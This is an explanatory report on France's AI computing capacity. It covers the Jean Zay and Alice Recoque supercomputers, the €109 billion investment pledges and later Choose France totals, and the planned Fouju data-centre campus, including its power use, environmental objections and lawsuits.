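# France's AI compute, data centres and the €109 billion investment pledges

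## The public supercomputers: Jean Zay and Alice Recoque

France's computing capacity for artificial intelligence is partly public and partly private. The state and the European Union pay for a handful of supercomputers that researchers can use free of charge. Private companies build data centres for profit and either use the computing time themselves or rent it out. Most of the €109 billion that President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2025 is for private projects. The public machines are much smaller but better documented, because public bodies publish what they bought, what it cost and who used it. The two most important are Jean Zay, which has run on the Saclay plateau near Paris since 2019, and Alice Recoque, a far larger machine due at Bruyères-le-Châtel, also near Paris.

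### Chips, precision and power

An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into parallel pieces, so developers train and run AI models on GPUs. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. CNRS, the national research organisation, runs Jean Zay through its computing centre IDRIS. The machine reaches 125.9 petaflops, according to CNRS's May 2025 press release *Jean Zay supercomputer*.

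The 125.9 petaflops figure is for calculations at 64-bit precision, which stores each number in 64 binary digits and keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits. Climate simulations need that precision because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks need much less, so developers commonly train them at 16 bits, and sometimes at 8 or fewer, which lets a chip do far more calculations per second. Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna, has a GPU section rated at 240 petaflops for 64-bit work and up to 10 exaflops for 16-bit AI work, according to EuroHPC JU, the European joint body that co-funds supercomputers with member states. The 16-bit figure is about forty times higher on the same chips, but it is a maximum that real programs seldom reach.

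The ratio also varies from chip to chip, because designers choose how much circuitry to give each precision. The TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test (solving a very large system of linear equations), so it measures performance in simulation better than in AI. A cluster built purely for AI can therefore train models faster than a machine that ranks above it. For training, it is more useful to know the number and generation of a machine's chips, how much memory they have, how fast the network between them is, and how many chips a single project can use at once.

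The other common measure is electrical power, in megawatts (MW), which is the usual one for private data centres. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. At Jean Zay, warm water carries this heat away from the chips, and CNRS estimates that the recovered heat is enough for the equivalent of 1,500 households on the plateau.

### Jean Zay since 2019

Jean Zay originated in a March 2018 report on AI by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, whose recommendations included a supercomputer designed for AI. The research ministry passed the request to GENCI, the public company that buys France's national research supercomputers. According to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l’Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, the company was already running a tender for a new simulation machine at IDRIS and added the AI researchers' needs to it. The resulting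 "converged" computer runs simulation and AI on the same hardware. It replaced a machine called Turing and was ten times as powerful.

GENCI has extended Jean Zay four times. Macron announced the fourth extension in June 2023 at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, and GENCI received €40 million for it. According to GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024), the money bought 1,456 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, four to a blade, in 14 racks, plus new storage. That works out at about €27,500 per chip, including the surrounding equipment. Eviden, then the supercomputer business of the French IT group Atos, won the contract in March 2024 and installed the racks in four months. General users got access in October 2024, and the official inauguration followed in May 2025. CNRS says the extension quadrupled the machine's computing power.

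The H100s are a minority of the chips at IDRIS. GENCI's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France* (2025), a set of slides from October, lists more than 3,800 Nvidia GPUs at the centre and more than 1,500 AMD chips at CINES, another national centre, in Montpellier. The national research machines therefore had more than 5,300 AI chips in 2025, of very mixed age. Leonardo alone has 13,824, although those are a generation older than the H100.

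In 2025 IDRIS also commissioned Dalia, a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia Blackwell chips that share 13 terabytes of memory. One of its first users was the ALMAnaCH team at Inria, the national computer science institute. The team planned three months of work on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret.

### Who gets time, and what they do with it

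Time on Jean Zay is free for open research, including research by companies. GENCI offers two types of access. Dynamic access is open all year, takes a few days to grant, and gives a project up to 50,000 GPU hours over a renewable one-year period. Regular access opens twice a year. An independent panel of scientists judges the applications, and a grant can reach several million hours. Neither type covers commercial service. A breast cancer start-up cited in GENCI's slides, for example, does its research on the national machines but serves its customers from Scaleway, a French cloud company.

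Thirteen "Grand Challenge" projects, nine industrial and four academic, were the first to use the new partition. They had its 1,456 chips to themselves during a three-month warm-up phase from July 2024. The French software company Linagora trained Lucie, an open-source language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 512 of the chips over three months, or about 1.1 million GPU hours if they ran without pause. Pleias, a start-up, trained a 3-billion-parameter model for the French administration on at least 48 chips, using only copyright-free text. A group around the CNRS astrophysicist François Lanusse trained a model on galaxy images and spectra. It became AION-1, which has over 3 billion parameters and is, according to GENCI, the largest AI model yet trained in physics. Owkin, a medical AI company, worked on images of tissue samples, and a Lorraine laboratory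 simulated mutations in the potassium channels of nerve cells on up to 256 chips.

These projects are useful but small by the standards of commercial language models, largely because GENCI divides computing time among many projects. Jean Zay and the Montpellier machine served 1,693 AI projects in 2025, up from 72 in 2019.

Demand is well ahead of supply. GENCI describes the shortage as chronic and puts the "saturation" of Jean Zay in 2025 at a factor of five. About 70% of the users in its survey expected to need more GPU time. The same document reports that GENCI's committee for AI research awarded 74 million GPU hours in 2025 but that its projects consumed only 36 million, which seems at odds with a shortage. (GENCI counts in hours of the V100, an older Nvidia chip, so an hour on an H100 counts for more than one.) Timing most likely explains the gap. The 74 million went to projects that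 began during the year, and since an award lasts for a year, many of them would have had months left to run in December. The factor of five probably reflects how much people asked for, which is an imprecise measure of need because applicants who expect cuts tend to ask for more.

Some of GENCI's other figures are inconsistent. It reports that companies ran 12% of the AI projects in 2025 and received 21% of the hours across all its GPUs, but consumed 70% of the hours on the new H100 partition, "around 630 thousand hours" a year. The 630,000 cannot be right, because by GENCI's own account LightOn, a Paris start-up, used 800,000 H100 hours on one model in 2025. The partition's 1,456 chips would supply about 12.8 million hours a year running non-stop, so the 70% would make sense if the true figure were 6.3 million and GENCI had made an error of a factor of ten. If the 70% is correct, the partition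 that the state bought for €40 million is mainly a free resource for companies doing open research, with Valeo, Linagora and Hugging Face among the heavy users. GENCI also writes that 2025 was the first year in which it gave more hours to AI applied to science than to AI research proper, which is hard to reconcile with an AI committee that awarded 74 million of roughly 100 million hours.

To support the whole scheme, GENCI cites the Court of Auditors, which examines public spending. In 2023, after consulting AI researchers, the Court judged the supercomputer "a pertinent measure, answering a real need". GENCI chose the quotation, and the judgement predates the H100 extension. It supports the 2018 decision to build a shared machine but does not show whether the machine is now large enough.

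### Alice Recoque

The Alice Recoque supercomputer is named after a French computer scientist who led AI strategy at the computer maker Bull in the 1980s. It will be Europe's second exascale supercomputer, after JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC will own it, and a consortium called Jules Verne will host it. Within the consortium, GENCI manages the project, and the atomic energy commission CEA will operate the machine at TGCC, its computing centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel. The Dutch and Greek research computing bodies, SURF and GRNET, are also members. The French AI company Mistral chose the same town for a private cluster.

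GENCI's *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden* (2025) describes the design of Alice Recoque, whose main section has 94 racks of AMD hardware. Each computing node joins one AMD "Venice" processor to four AMD MI430X GPUs, according to *An overview of TGCC*, slides by Lardjane, the head of the centre. This section should sustain more than one exaflop on the TOP500's 64-bit test, about eight times Jean Zay's figure. A smaller section, for programs that cannot use GPUs, would have over 100,000 cores in Rhea2 processors from the European designer SiPearl. In November 2025, GENCI and EuroHPC presented the use of SiPearl's processors as settled, but EuroHPC's current list of machines describes it only as "likely".

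Alice Recoque's AI capacity is harder to estimate. In its release, GENCI promises more AI processing power than "the leading supercomputers in the world today", but the technical notes limit this to "some of" them. The release doesn't include the machine's speed at 16 or 8 bits or its number of GPUs. It does list 432 gigabytes of memory per GPU, compared with 80 for each H100 in Jean Zay, and the extra memory helps with large models.

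Alice Recoque's main section should draw less than 15 MW, and CEA has added 24 MW of electrical capacity to the site for it. A one-gigawatt private campus would draw about 67 times as much as Alice Recoque.

Two prices are quoted for Alice Recoque. EuroHPC announced the contract with Eviden on 18 November 2025, and EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) puts it at €354.8 million, which covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. GENCI's figure of €554 million is the cost of the whole project over five years of operation. A decision by EuroHPC JU (2023) had split an earlier total of €541.7 million into €334.8 million to acquire the machine and €206.9 million to operate it. The total has since risen slightly, and Lardjane's slides put it at €559 million. The contract price matches the estimate in EuroHPC JU's *New Call to Procure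 the European Exascale Supercomputer, Alice Recoque* (2024), which suggests that the bidders competed on how capable a machine they could offer for a known sum.

EuroHPC pays half the cost of Alice Recoque. For the original €542 million, CEA's *Decision of EuroHPC Joint Undertaking to host and operate a new European* (2023) listed €271 million from EuroHPC, €8 million from the Netherlands and €263 million mainly from the French government. The partners will share computing time in proportion to what they invest, so on those figures France will allocate a little under half of it, though Greece has since joined. French researchers can also apply for time in EuroHPC's half, in competition with the rest of Europe. The machine replaces GENCI's 20-petaflop Joliot-Curie.

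### A date that keeps moving

In June 2023 CEA expected to have the machine in its building at the end of 2025. A year later, GENCI's chief executive, Philippe Lavocat, said in the company's *Signature of the Hosting Agreement for the Second European Exascale Supercomputer* (2024) that it would be "operational within two years", so by mid-2026. EuroHPC opened the tender that September without giving a delivery date. In October 2025 GENCI's slides gave "2026+" for the start of production. Lardjane's timetable lists deliveries from the second quarter of 2026, the 64-bit speed test in the second quarter of 2027 and production at some point in 2027. GENCI's *Alice Recoque* (2026), dated 3 March, gives the end of 2027, about eighteen months later than Lavocat's date.

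Installation of Alice Recoque seems to have begun before the computer's arrival, since none of the sources cited here mentions a rack in place. CEA's *Exascale computing and Alice Recoque at TGCC*, an undated page, describes the machine as "currently being installed", but it goes on to describe Bull laying power and cooling connections before putting in the raised floor. CEA has finished the heavy building work, including 67 piles under the machine room to support racks weighing up to 2.8 tonnes per square metre. In June 2026 the conference abstract *Alice Recoque, shaping (post) Exascale services in Europe* (2026) put the start of deployment at the end of the year. On 16 November EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) described preparations for an arrival in 2027.

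The factory's output gives a rough check on the date. Bull, which has taken over the contract from Eviden, raised production at its Angers plant from 6 to 12 racks a month this autumn and plans 24 a month in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Bull удвоила мощности по производству суперкомпьютерных стоек во Франции* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press. At 12 a month, 94 racks take about eight months. Bull must also build another 94 for LUMI-AI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, according to Leroy's report on a visit to the plant, *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain* (2026). The end of 2027 therefore looks feasible, but a speed test by June looks tight unless Bull had built many of the racks before the autumn.

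### The state as manufacturer

Bull is the revived name of Eviden's former supercomputer business. The French state bought it from Atos for €404 million, ServerNews reports, and Leroy dates the nationalisation to March 2026. The state now owns the company that builds its largest research computer, as well as 49% of GENCI, which manages the project. The purchase probably had a partly military motive, since Leroy lists simulations for the nuclear deterrent among the uses of such machines.

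Bull has continued to win business abroad under state ownership. Its first large order under the new owner, for LUMI-AI, is worth €387 million, according to Kelly's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (2026). (Leroy gives €38 million for LUMI-AI, surely a misprint, and €365 million for Alice Recoque, which is above the official price.) The rebuilt Angers plant, which cost €80 million, opened on 2 October, and Boursorama's *Supercalculateurs* (2026) also reports a doubling of capacity.

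The takeover changes French AI capacity less than official statements imply by repeatedly using the word "sovereign". France keeps control of the design of the racks, the cooling and the BXI network that links the processors, but Bull still depends on AMD and Nvidia for the GPUs needed to train AI models.

### AI Factory France and the gigafactories

EuroHPC's support programme for these machines backs 19 "AI Factories" across Europe, which help researchers, start-ups and public services use its supercomputers. AI Factory France, led by GENCI and Inria, has 20 partners and a budget of €30 million over three years. It offers a single entry point for computing time, training and expert help, through a web portal that opened on 3 June 2026, according to GENCI. Between March and October 2025, before the formal launch, GENCI counted 592 AI projects admitted through dynamic access and 81 through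 regular access, 109 of them from industry. Those projects ran on GENCI's existing machines. Apart from Dalia's 72 chips, the programme has so far provided people and services. Its large addition of hardware is to be Alice Recoque.

The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" are meant to be much larger. The June 2026 abstract on Alice Recoque still called them "upcoming". A French gigafactory would add to everything described here, but it should be counted only as an announcement until the EU has chosen a site and someone has ordered the chips.

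## What the €109 billion consisted of

On Sunday 9 February 2025, the evening before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris, Macron said on France 2 and an Indian news channel that €109 billion would go into AI in France "over the next few years". According to Techworld BD, he called it "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the American data-centre venture that President Trump had announced in January with a headline figure of $500 billion.

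### The comparison with Stargate

Macron said the €109 billion was in the same ratio to France as Stargate was to the United States, which is roughly true if he meant population. The sum was worth about $112 billion, or 22% of Stargate's figure, and France has about a fifth as many people as the United States. Mezha's *Macron announces €109 billion investment for AI development in France and Europe* (2025) explains the comparison by population. At the summit the next day, Macron compared the two countries "as a market", which is a different measure (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The French economy is about a ninth the size of the American one, so relative to GDP the French sum was about twice as large as Stargate.

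The Stargate and French figures cover different things. Stargate was a single joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, while the €109 billion combined the French plans of a dozen investors, some of which went back to 2020. Outside Stargate, the big American technology companies spent more than 100 billion on data centres and computing power in 2024 alone, according to the think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025). The French total would be far smaller than all American AI investment.

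Neither sum was committed money. Evertiq's *Stargate on the Seine* reports that the Stargate partners planned to spend "up to" $500 billion. Macron told the summit that the French investments were "confirmed", but three months later the government's own press kit, France Diplomatie's *8e édition du Sommet* (2025), more accurately called them investment intentions.

### The list behind the total

Business France, the state's investment promotion agency, listed the pledges in *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure with a preface by Macron. The brochure does not show how the total of "more than €109 billion" was calculated, but its figures add up to €108.9 billion using the top of every range.

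| Investor | € billion | Purpose | Period | Form of commitment in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and French partners | up to 50 | 1 GW AI campus | Not given | Framework agreement between the two states |
| Brookfield | 20 | Up to 15 for data centres, 5 for related infrastructure | To 2030 | Announced plan |
| Fluidstack | 10 | First phase of a supercomputer of up to 1 GW | Launch in 2026 | Memorandum of understanding |
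| Amazon | 6 | Cloud infrastructure | To 2031 | Existing company plan |
| Digital Realty | 6 | Data centres around Paris and Marseille | From 2020 | Partly built; up to 1 only "potentially" |
| Apollo | up to 5 | Finance for energy projects | Not given | Offer of finance |
| evroc | up to 4 | 96 MW data centre at Mougins | Completion in 2025 | Announced project with a named site |
| Prologis | 3.5 | 400 MW project near Paris | Delivery in 2030 | Announced project |
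| Iliad | 3 | Data centres, cloud chips, research laboratory | Not given | Company plan |
| Equinix | 0.63 | Data centres | Not given | Planned addition to a 2022 programme |
| Telehouse | 0.4 | Space for up to 25,000 GPUs | Opening in 2026 | Memorandum of understanding |
| Sesterce | 0.4 | Data centre in the Drôme | Not given | Announced first phase |

The UAE campus makes the biggest difference to the total. The brochure gives only "up to €50 billion", but the range reported that week was €30–50 billion, and the member of parliament Philippe Latombe used it in *Intelligence artificielle*, a question to the government. At €30 billion, the total drops to €88.9 billion. Other entries also give a maximum but no minimum. The amounts that the brochure qualifies with "up to" (the UAE's 50, Brookfield's 15 for data centres, Apollo's 5, evroc's 4 and Digital Realty's last 1) sum to €75 billion,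 more than two thirds of the total.

Some of the total also came from earlier plans. Amazon had presented €1.2 billion of its plan in May 2024 at Choose France, the government's annual investment summit. Digital Realty's figure included more than €5 billion for a building programme that began in 2020, so the company had already spent part of it. The Tunisian magazine Managers dates the announcement of the UAE campus to 6 February, three days before Macron went on television, and The Edge Singapore also describes it as previously announced. It seems fair to treat the campus as part of the summit package, since the two governments clearly timed it for that week. Even without the campus, about €11 billion of the total was in plans that predate 2025.

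Apollo's €5 billion was for energy, so it would not directly add computing capacity. The brochure gives no sum for two of the more concrete projects, so they are not counted in the total. One is a cluster that Mistral planned to have running in Essonne by the summer of 2025, and the other is a second site for Eclairion, a French company that hosts supercomputers.

### Private pledges and public money

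French public spending on AI is far smaller. Business France lists €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and another €1 billion since then from France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan. This €2.5 billion, about 2% of the February pledges, paid for Jean Zay and its extension, but also for research institutes, university chairs and doctoral programmes.

The pledges were less clearly private than the label implies. McKay's *France Announces €109 Billion AI Investment Package to Compete with US* counts €10 billion from Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, as private money. The official list omits this entry and still totals €109 billion. Bpifrance later joined the UAE project as a partner, alongside MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi state.

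The state also offers large data centres lower charges. For each megawatt-hour, they can qualify for a tax rebate of €10.50 and a discount of €5.70 on network fees. Together these would save a 1 GW campus running continuously about €140 million a year.

### From a pledge to a working data centre

Most of the investments in the table were at a very early stage in February 2025. A statement of intent such as Apollo's is not binding. A memorandum of understanding is signed, but normally does not oblige either side to invest. Fluidstack had one with the French government, according to Stargardter, who compiled a list of the pledges for Reuters, and Telehouse had one with an engineering firm.

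The investor then needs a site with a grid connection. In May 2025, the French energy regulator approved a "fast track" for projects between 400 MW and 1 GW. The state temporarily reserves power at a suitable site, and whoever wins the land also gets the reserved power. The developer then signs a connection contract with RTE, which operates the high-voltage grid. RTE guarantees the power by a set date, generally in 2028 or 2029, and the developer provides technical and financial guarantees in return. This is probably the first point at which withdrawing becomes expensive.

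Permits add more time. Business France estimates that an authorisation takes six months at best, down from nine. Lawsuits can take much longer. The government expected to save 9 to 18 months just by removing one level of appeal in cases against data centres.

Financing "closes" when lenders and shareholders sign contracts that oblige them to pay. They usually want the site, power and permits in place first, and often a customer too, so the announced money is among the last things to become certain. Construction follows, then the chips are installed, and only then is computing capacity available. One company can have projects at several stages at once. By May 2025 Digital Realty had started work on a €300 million data centre in Marseille, while its €2 billion campus at Dugny, near Paris, had a building permit.

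The best official count of progress, from January 2026, is in the ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). Developers were seeking 28.6 GW of power in France, and about a fifth of it, 5.8 GW, had both a site and connection commitments. The ministry said that more than 75% of the 13 investors behind the summit announcements had secured a site or were "in the course of" securing one, so the figure includes unfinished deals. It gave no numbers for permits, closed financing or construction.

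### What a gigawatt costs

Investment sums are a poor measure of capacity because investors count different things in their totals. A property developer may count only the land, the building, and the power and cooling equipment, and leave tenants to supply the computers. A cloud company also counts the chips, which usually cost more than everything else combined. Dividing each sum by the planned capacity shows the difference. The figures for Phoenix, Verne and Nebius are from the press kit for the June 2026 Choose France summit, *9e édition du Sommet* (2026).

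| Project | € billion | Capacity | € billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Group, French sites | up to 4 | 500 MW | 8 |
| Prologis, February 2025 | 3.5 | 400 MW | 9 |
| Verne and Ardian | up to 5 | 500 MW | 10 |
| SoftBank, first phase | 45 | 3.1 GW | 14.5 |
| Nebius | over 8 | 240 MW | 33 |
| evroc | up to 4 | 96 MW | 42 |
| UAE, first campus | 30–50 | 1 GW | 30–50 |

Prologis is a logistics landlord, and its price is consistent with the cost of buildings and power. Nebius rents out computing time and evroc's plan specifies up to 50,000 GPUs, so their figures almost certainly include chips. The UAE range is consistent with theirs.

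SoftBank's figure of €14.5 billion per gigawatt is harder to interpret because the company did not specify in its announcement whether chips are included. A rough calculation suggests that most of them are not. The evroc design allows about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, so a gigawatt would run about 520,000 GPUs. At the roughly €27,500 per chip that GENCI paid for Jean Zay's H100 extension, they would cost about €14.3 billion, leaving almost nothing for the buildings, and newer chips generally cost more. But SoftBank's figure is well above the price of an empty data centre, so it may cover some of the chips or unusually expensive power equipment. Groupe d'études géopolitiques made a similar estimate in February 2025, pricing 20 GW at €250–300 billion, or €12.5–15 billion per gigawatt.

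SoftBank's €45 billion and the UAE's €50 billion are similar sums, but one is for three times as much power as the other. Likewise, the €109 billion total would pay for about 11 GW of buildings with power but no computers at €10 billion per gigawatt, or less than 3 GW of working machines at €40 billion per gigawatt.

### SoftBank's pledge

On 30 May 2026, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that is also a partner in Stargate, made the largest French pledge so far, promising "up to" €75 billion for 5 GW (SoftBank Group, 2026). The first phase is €45 billion for 3.1 GW by 2031, at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. Macron had met SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, in Japan in early April and challenged him to have the deal ready by 1 June.

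The three sites were at different stages. At Bosquel, a joint venture between SoftBank and Sesterce had won the right to develop a 1 GW campus, according to a separate release by SoftBank Group (2026). At Bouchain, the state-owned power company EDF had named SoftBank preferred bidder for a 400 MW data centre on the site of a former power station (webhosting.today, 2026). To reach the planned total, Dunkirk would have to provide about 1.7 GW.

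Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, described the three gigawatts as "certain and firm" and expected the sites to be finished between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2030. "Certain and firm" seems too strong for a project with a preferred bidder at one site and no published financing at any of them. The remaining €30 billion is even less certain. Macron said that other sites had been identified, but neither he nor SoftBank named them, and webhosting.today notes that this phase depends on the first one staying on schedule and on SoftBank's finances remaining sound.

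### Why the rounds do not add up

The government has announced further totals since February 2025, and each includes money already counted in an earlier total or money unrelated to AI.

The May 2025 Choose France summit produced €40.8 billion in announced investment, then a record. France Diplomatie acknowledges that €20.8 billion of it came from Brookfield, MGX and Digital Realty acting on their AI summit pledges. The overlap is probably larger, because the press kit does not count Prologis among the repeats. Prologis presented 584 MW of data centres near Paris, which equals the 400 MW project plus the 184 MW of secured French capacity in the February brochure. The press kit also gives 2035 for full completion, while the brochure gave 2030 for delivery of the project.

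In June 2026, pledges at the Choose France summit reached €93 billion across 71 projects. Macron said this included only the first €45 billion from SoftBank. Brookfield raised its plan from €20 billion to €30 billion, and the organisers must have counted only the extra €10 billion, because with the full €30 billion the largest AI projects alone would exceed €93 billion. MGX added €7.5 billion for a second site. Together with Nebius, Verne and Phoenix, these pledges come to €79.5 billion, or about 85% of the total. The rest went to projects ranging from wind farms to parcel lockers, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Some of the "AI" money outside data centres also buys no computing capacity. Databricks, an American software company, put its €258 million into staff, training and expanding its business.

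The most recent Choose France event, on 23 November 2026, was for French companies in all sectors. The headline total was €42.5 billion across 273 projects, but only 81 projects, worth €14.9 billion, were new, according to Xinhua's *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026). (The summary of Euronews' *Nearly €15 billion in new investments announced at all-French Choose France summit* (2026) mistakenly attributes the €14.9 billion to all 273 projects.) The largest project was a €9.5 billion modernisation of the Paris airports. The two main data-centre projects were a €3 billion joint venture between Orange and the asset manager Morrison, which targets 400 MW and builds on Orange's existing sites, and a €110 million investment by Calcore in a Normandy site with no stated capacity or opening date, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France : les data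 centers au cœur des investissements dans le numérique* (2026).

Official statements can make it hard to tell announced investment from delivered investment. In his June speech, Macron said that earlier Choose France summits had brought in €87 billion of foreign investment, "confirmed, delivered". The press kit for the same summit gives €87 billion as the total of all announcements from 2018 to 2025. That total includes €40.8 billion from the previous year, much of it for data centres that had not yet been built.

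Adding the February 2025 figure to the three later totals gives about €285 billion. A more careful sum adds the €108.9 billion, the €79.5 billion for AI infrastructure from June 2026 and the €3.1 billion from November, for a total of roughly €190 billion, still using the top of every range. Even this may count some money twice, because MGX's €7.5 billion for a second site could be part of the UAE's original €50 billion.

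## What became of the main projects

Three pledges, from the UAE, Brookfield and Fluidstack, make up €80 billion of the €108.9 billion on the February 2025 list. By late 2026 the UAE campus had permits for its first three buildings, Brookfield had raised its total by half, and Fluidstack had reportedly pulled out.

### The UAE campus at Fouju

The site is about 70 hectares of farmland at Fouju, a village of 650 people about 40 km from Paris. The project company, Campus IA, belongs to MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. It plans to build 11 data centres and a training centre.

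*Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), published by Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the local federation of communes, gives the dates of the project's main steps. The Paris region was named as the data centre's location at the Choose France summit in May 2025. Campus IA held a voluntary public consultation that October and November, and RTE signed a fast-track connection contract on 26 January 2026. Three commissioners held a public inquiry from 30 April to 30 May. The prefect (the state's local representative) issued environmental permits on 29 July, two months after the inquiry ended, which is quick for a project of this size. The building permit for the first phase followed on 28 August.

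It is less clear how much building has begun. The federation says work starts in September 2026, but it also lists the first phase's works under "2027–2028", and archaeologists are due to dig across 15 hectares until the end of 2026. The autumn's work is therefore probably site preparation. Campus IA did hire the construction group Eiffage in June to build a high-voltage substation and shared infrastructure for more than €120 million (Pattanaik, 2026, *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site*).

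The first phase, due in early 2028, consists of three data centres, the training building and a substation. *Projet Campus IA* (2026), an unsigned set of slides by opponents of the campus, dates the second phase to 2030–2032 and the third to 2034–2038.

The slides also show who would pay the €50 billion. Campus IA would spend €300 million on shared infrastructure, data-centre developers €12–15 billion on the buildings, and the operators and their customers up to €35 billion on equipment. If that is right, Campus IA, which the four partners own, would pay less than 1% of the total, and the rest would depend on developers and tenants, most of whom have yet to sign. The usual description of the campus as a €50 billion Emirati investment would also be wrong, unless MGX also finances the buildings and the chips.

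### Four figures for its power

Published figures for the campus range from about 850 MW to 1.6 GW, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 GW | Round number in the February 2025 announcement |
| 1,400 MW | Maximum power of the grid connection |
| 1,200 MW | Highest expected use, including cooling |
| 848 MW | The computers alone |

The last three figures are from the opponents' slides. The first building shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a 130 MW connection for 80 MW of computers. (The upper figure of 1.6 GW comes from a question in parliament and seems to have no other basis.)

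The regional environmental authority, the MRAe, reviews impact studies and gives an advisory opinion. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, presents the authority's figure of around 850 MW as the site's total consumption, but the figure almost certainly covers only the computers. The report also equates it with the consumption of 200,000 typical French homes, a comparison the slides repeat. That number of homes is about ten times too low. The campus could use up to 10.5 TWh a year, enough for around two million homes at roughly 5 MWh each.

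The 10.5 TWh is a ceiling, because it is what the site would use running at a full 1,200 MW all year. The national rail network uses 7 TWh, according to Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre*, citing the energy news service Montel. RTE told Montel that data centres connected in the past two to three years were using only about 20% of the power they had requested. At that rate Fouju would draw 280 MW. Its long-run draw is likely to be well above that, because AI clusters tend to run closer to full power than ordinary data centres and new sites take time to fill.

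Only the first phase matters for computing capacity in 2028. Its first building has 80 MW for computers. The slides give a range of 48 to 96 MW per building, so its three buildings together would have 176 to 272 MW, a fifth to a third of the full campus.

### What the environmental authority objected to

The MRAe called the project's scale "extraordinary", AFP reported. Its main concerns were the backup generators, leaks from the cooling system and waste heat.

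The campus would have 613 generators, which need regular testing. Compare the Cloud gives their combined capacity as 4.6 GW, roughly that of EDF's entire fleet of fuel-burning power stations. That is more than three times the grid connection, which is implausible as electrical output. French environmental permits rate generators by the heat in the fuel they burn, and an engine turns around 40% of that into electricity, so the real output is probably about 1.8 GW. The article also puts the generators' fuel needs at 30,000 tonnes a year, but the slides describe more than 30,000 tonnes stored in tanks. The annual figure looks like a misreading, since that amount would run all the generators for about three days, a normal reserve for a data centre.

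According to the slides, the developers' modelling found that maintenance testing of the generators could push nitrogen dioxide above the World Health Organization's daily guideline at a prison for at least 1,000 people planned less than 100 metres away. If the generators ran in an emergency, people working nearby could be exposed to levels above the hourly toxicity threshold.

To cool the computers, 680 rooftop units would circulate 514 tonnes of the refrigerant R1234ze. About 15 tonnes would leak each year, and the refrigerant breaks down into a persistent pollutant that is very hard to remove from water. The slides also mistakenly list its warming effect as 14,800 times that of CO2, which is the value for a different gas, HFC-23; the value for R1234ze is below 10. The developers have considered using the waste heat to warm the prison, greenhouses that do not yet exist, and the town of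 Melun, 10 km away. Fouju's mayor accepts that there is no plan to reuse all of it.

The slides quote the MRAe as saying that the site would have fallen under the Seveso rules if the developers had declared all of it in a single file. These rules are the EU's stricter regime for places that store large amounts of dangerous substances. The permits of 29 July went to three separate companies, one for each data centre, so the stricter regime has not applied so far. This doesn't show that Campus IA divided the site to avoid the rules, since different developers are meant to own different buildings.

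### The village, the jobs and the lawsuits

Fouju's annual budget is €650,000, and running costs take 90% of it. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, expects the data centre to bring in millions of euros a year, which could pay for pavements, a renovated school or help for people at home. He told AFP that other uses proposed for the land would have brought more traffic, and that the site is 2.8 km from the village. The developers promise 300 to 500 permanent jobs.

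For a village of 650 people, tax revenue is a strong argument for the project. Jobs are a weaker argument, because even 500 jobs on a €50 billion project works out at €100 million per job.

Residents who spoke to AFP were worried about years of construction and about the village growing around the site. FNE 77, the local branch of a national environmental federation, conceded that the tax income could be significant but argued that the planning documents played down the disruption. Its head, Jean-François Dupont, said that the group accepts the need for data centres, "but not monsters like this one". About 100 people came to a protest picnic at the end of May, and the federation's regional branch launched a petition, GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*

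Environmental groups took the dispute to court in August. Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), a column attacking the lawsuits, counted five challenges by 9 October, and two weeks later Blot counted six in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. In France, a challenge does not stop work unless a judge orders a suspension, so Campus IA can keep building. But lenders often hold back until challenges to a permit are over, so the lawsuits may threaten the 2028 date more by delaying financing than by stopping construction.

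Fouju is the largest target of a wider movement against data centres. In *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)*, a sympathetic investigation for an ecological review, Celnik (2026) counts 80 data-centre projects in France that would together use as much power as 18 nuclear reactors. Opponents of another data centre asked the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble to suspend its building permit because the developer had done no impact study for a project of at least 40 MW.

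### Who would use it

The government defends the campus partly on grounds of sovereignty. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing member of parliament for the area, attacked that claim in January 2026, arguing that the money was Emirati, the critical technology came from Nvidia, and the big American platforms stood to benefit. In a reply recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Centre de données à Fouju*, a minister pointed out that data held in France comes under European law and that French electricity is abundant and low-carbon, but he did not address who the customers would be.

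In July, a representative of Bpifrance told a parliamentary hearing that most of the demand for plots was from American companies, which supports Saint-Martin on that point. European law would still apply to data at Fouju, as the minister said, but American law can also oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

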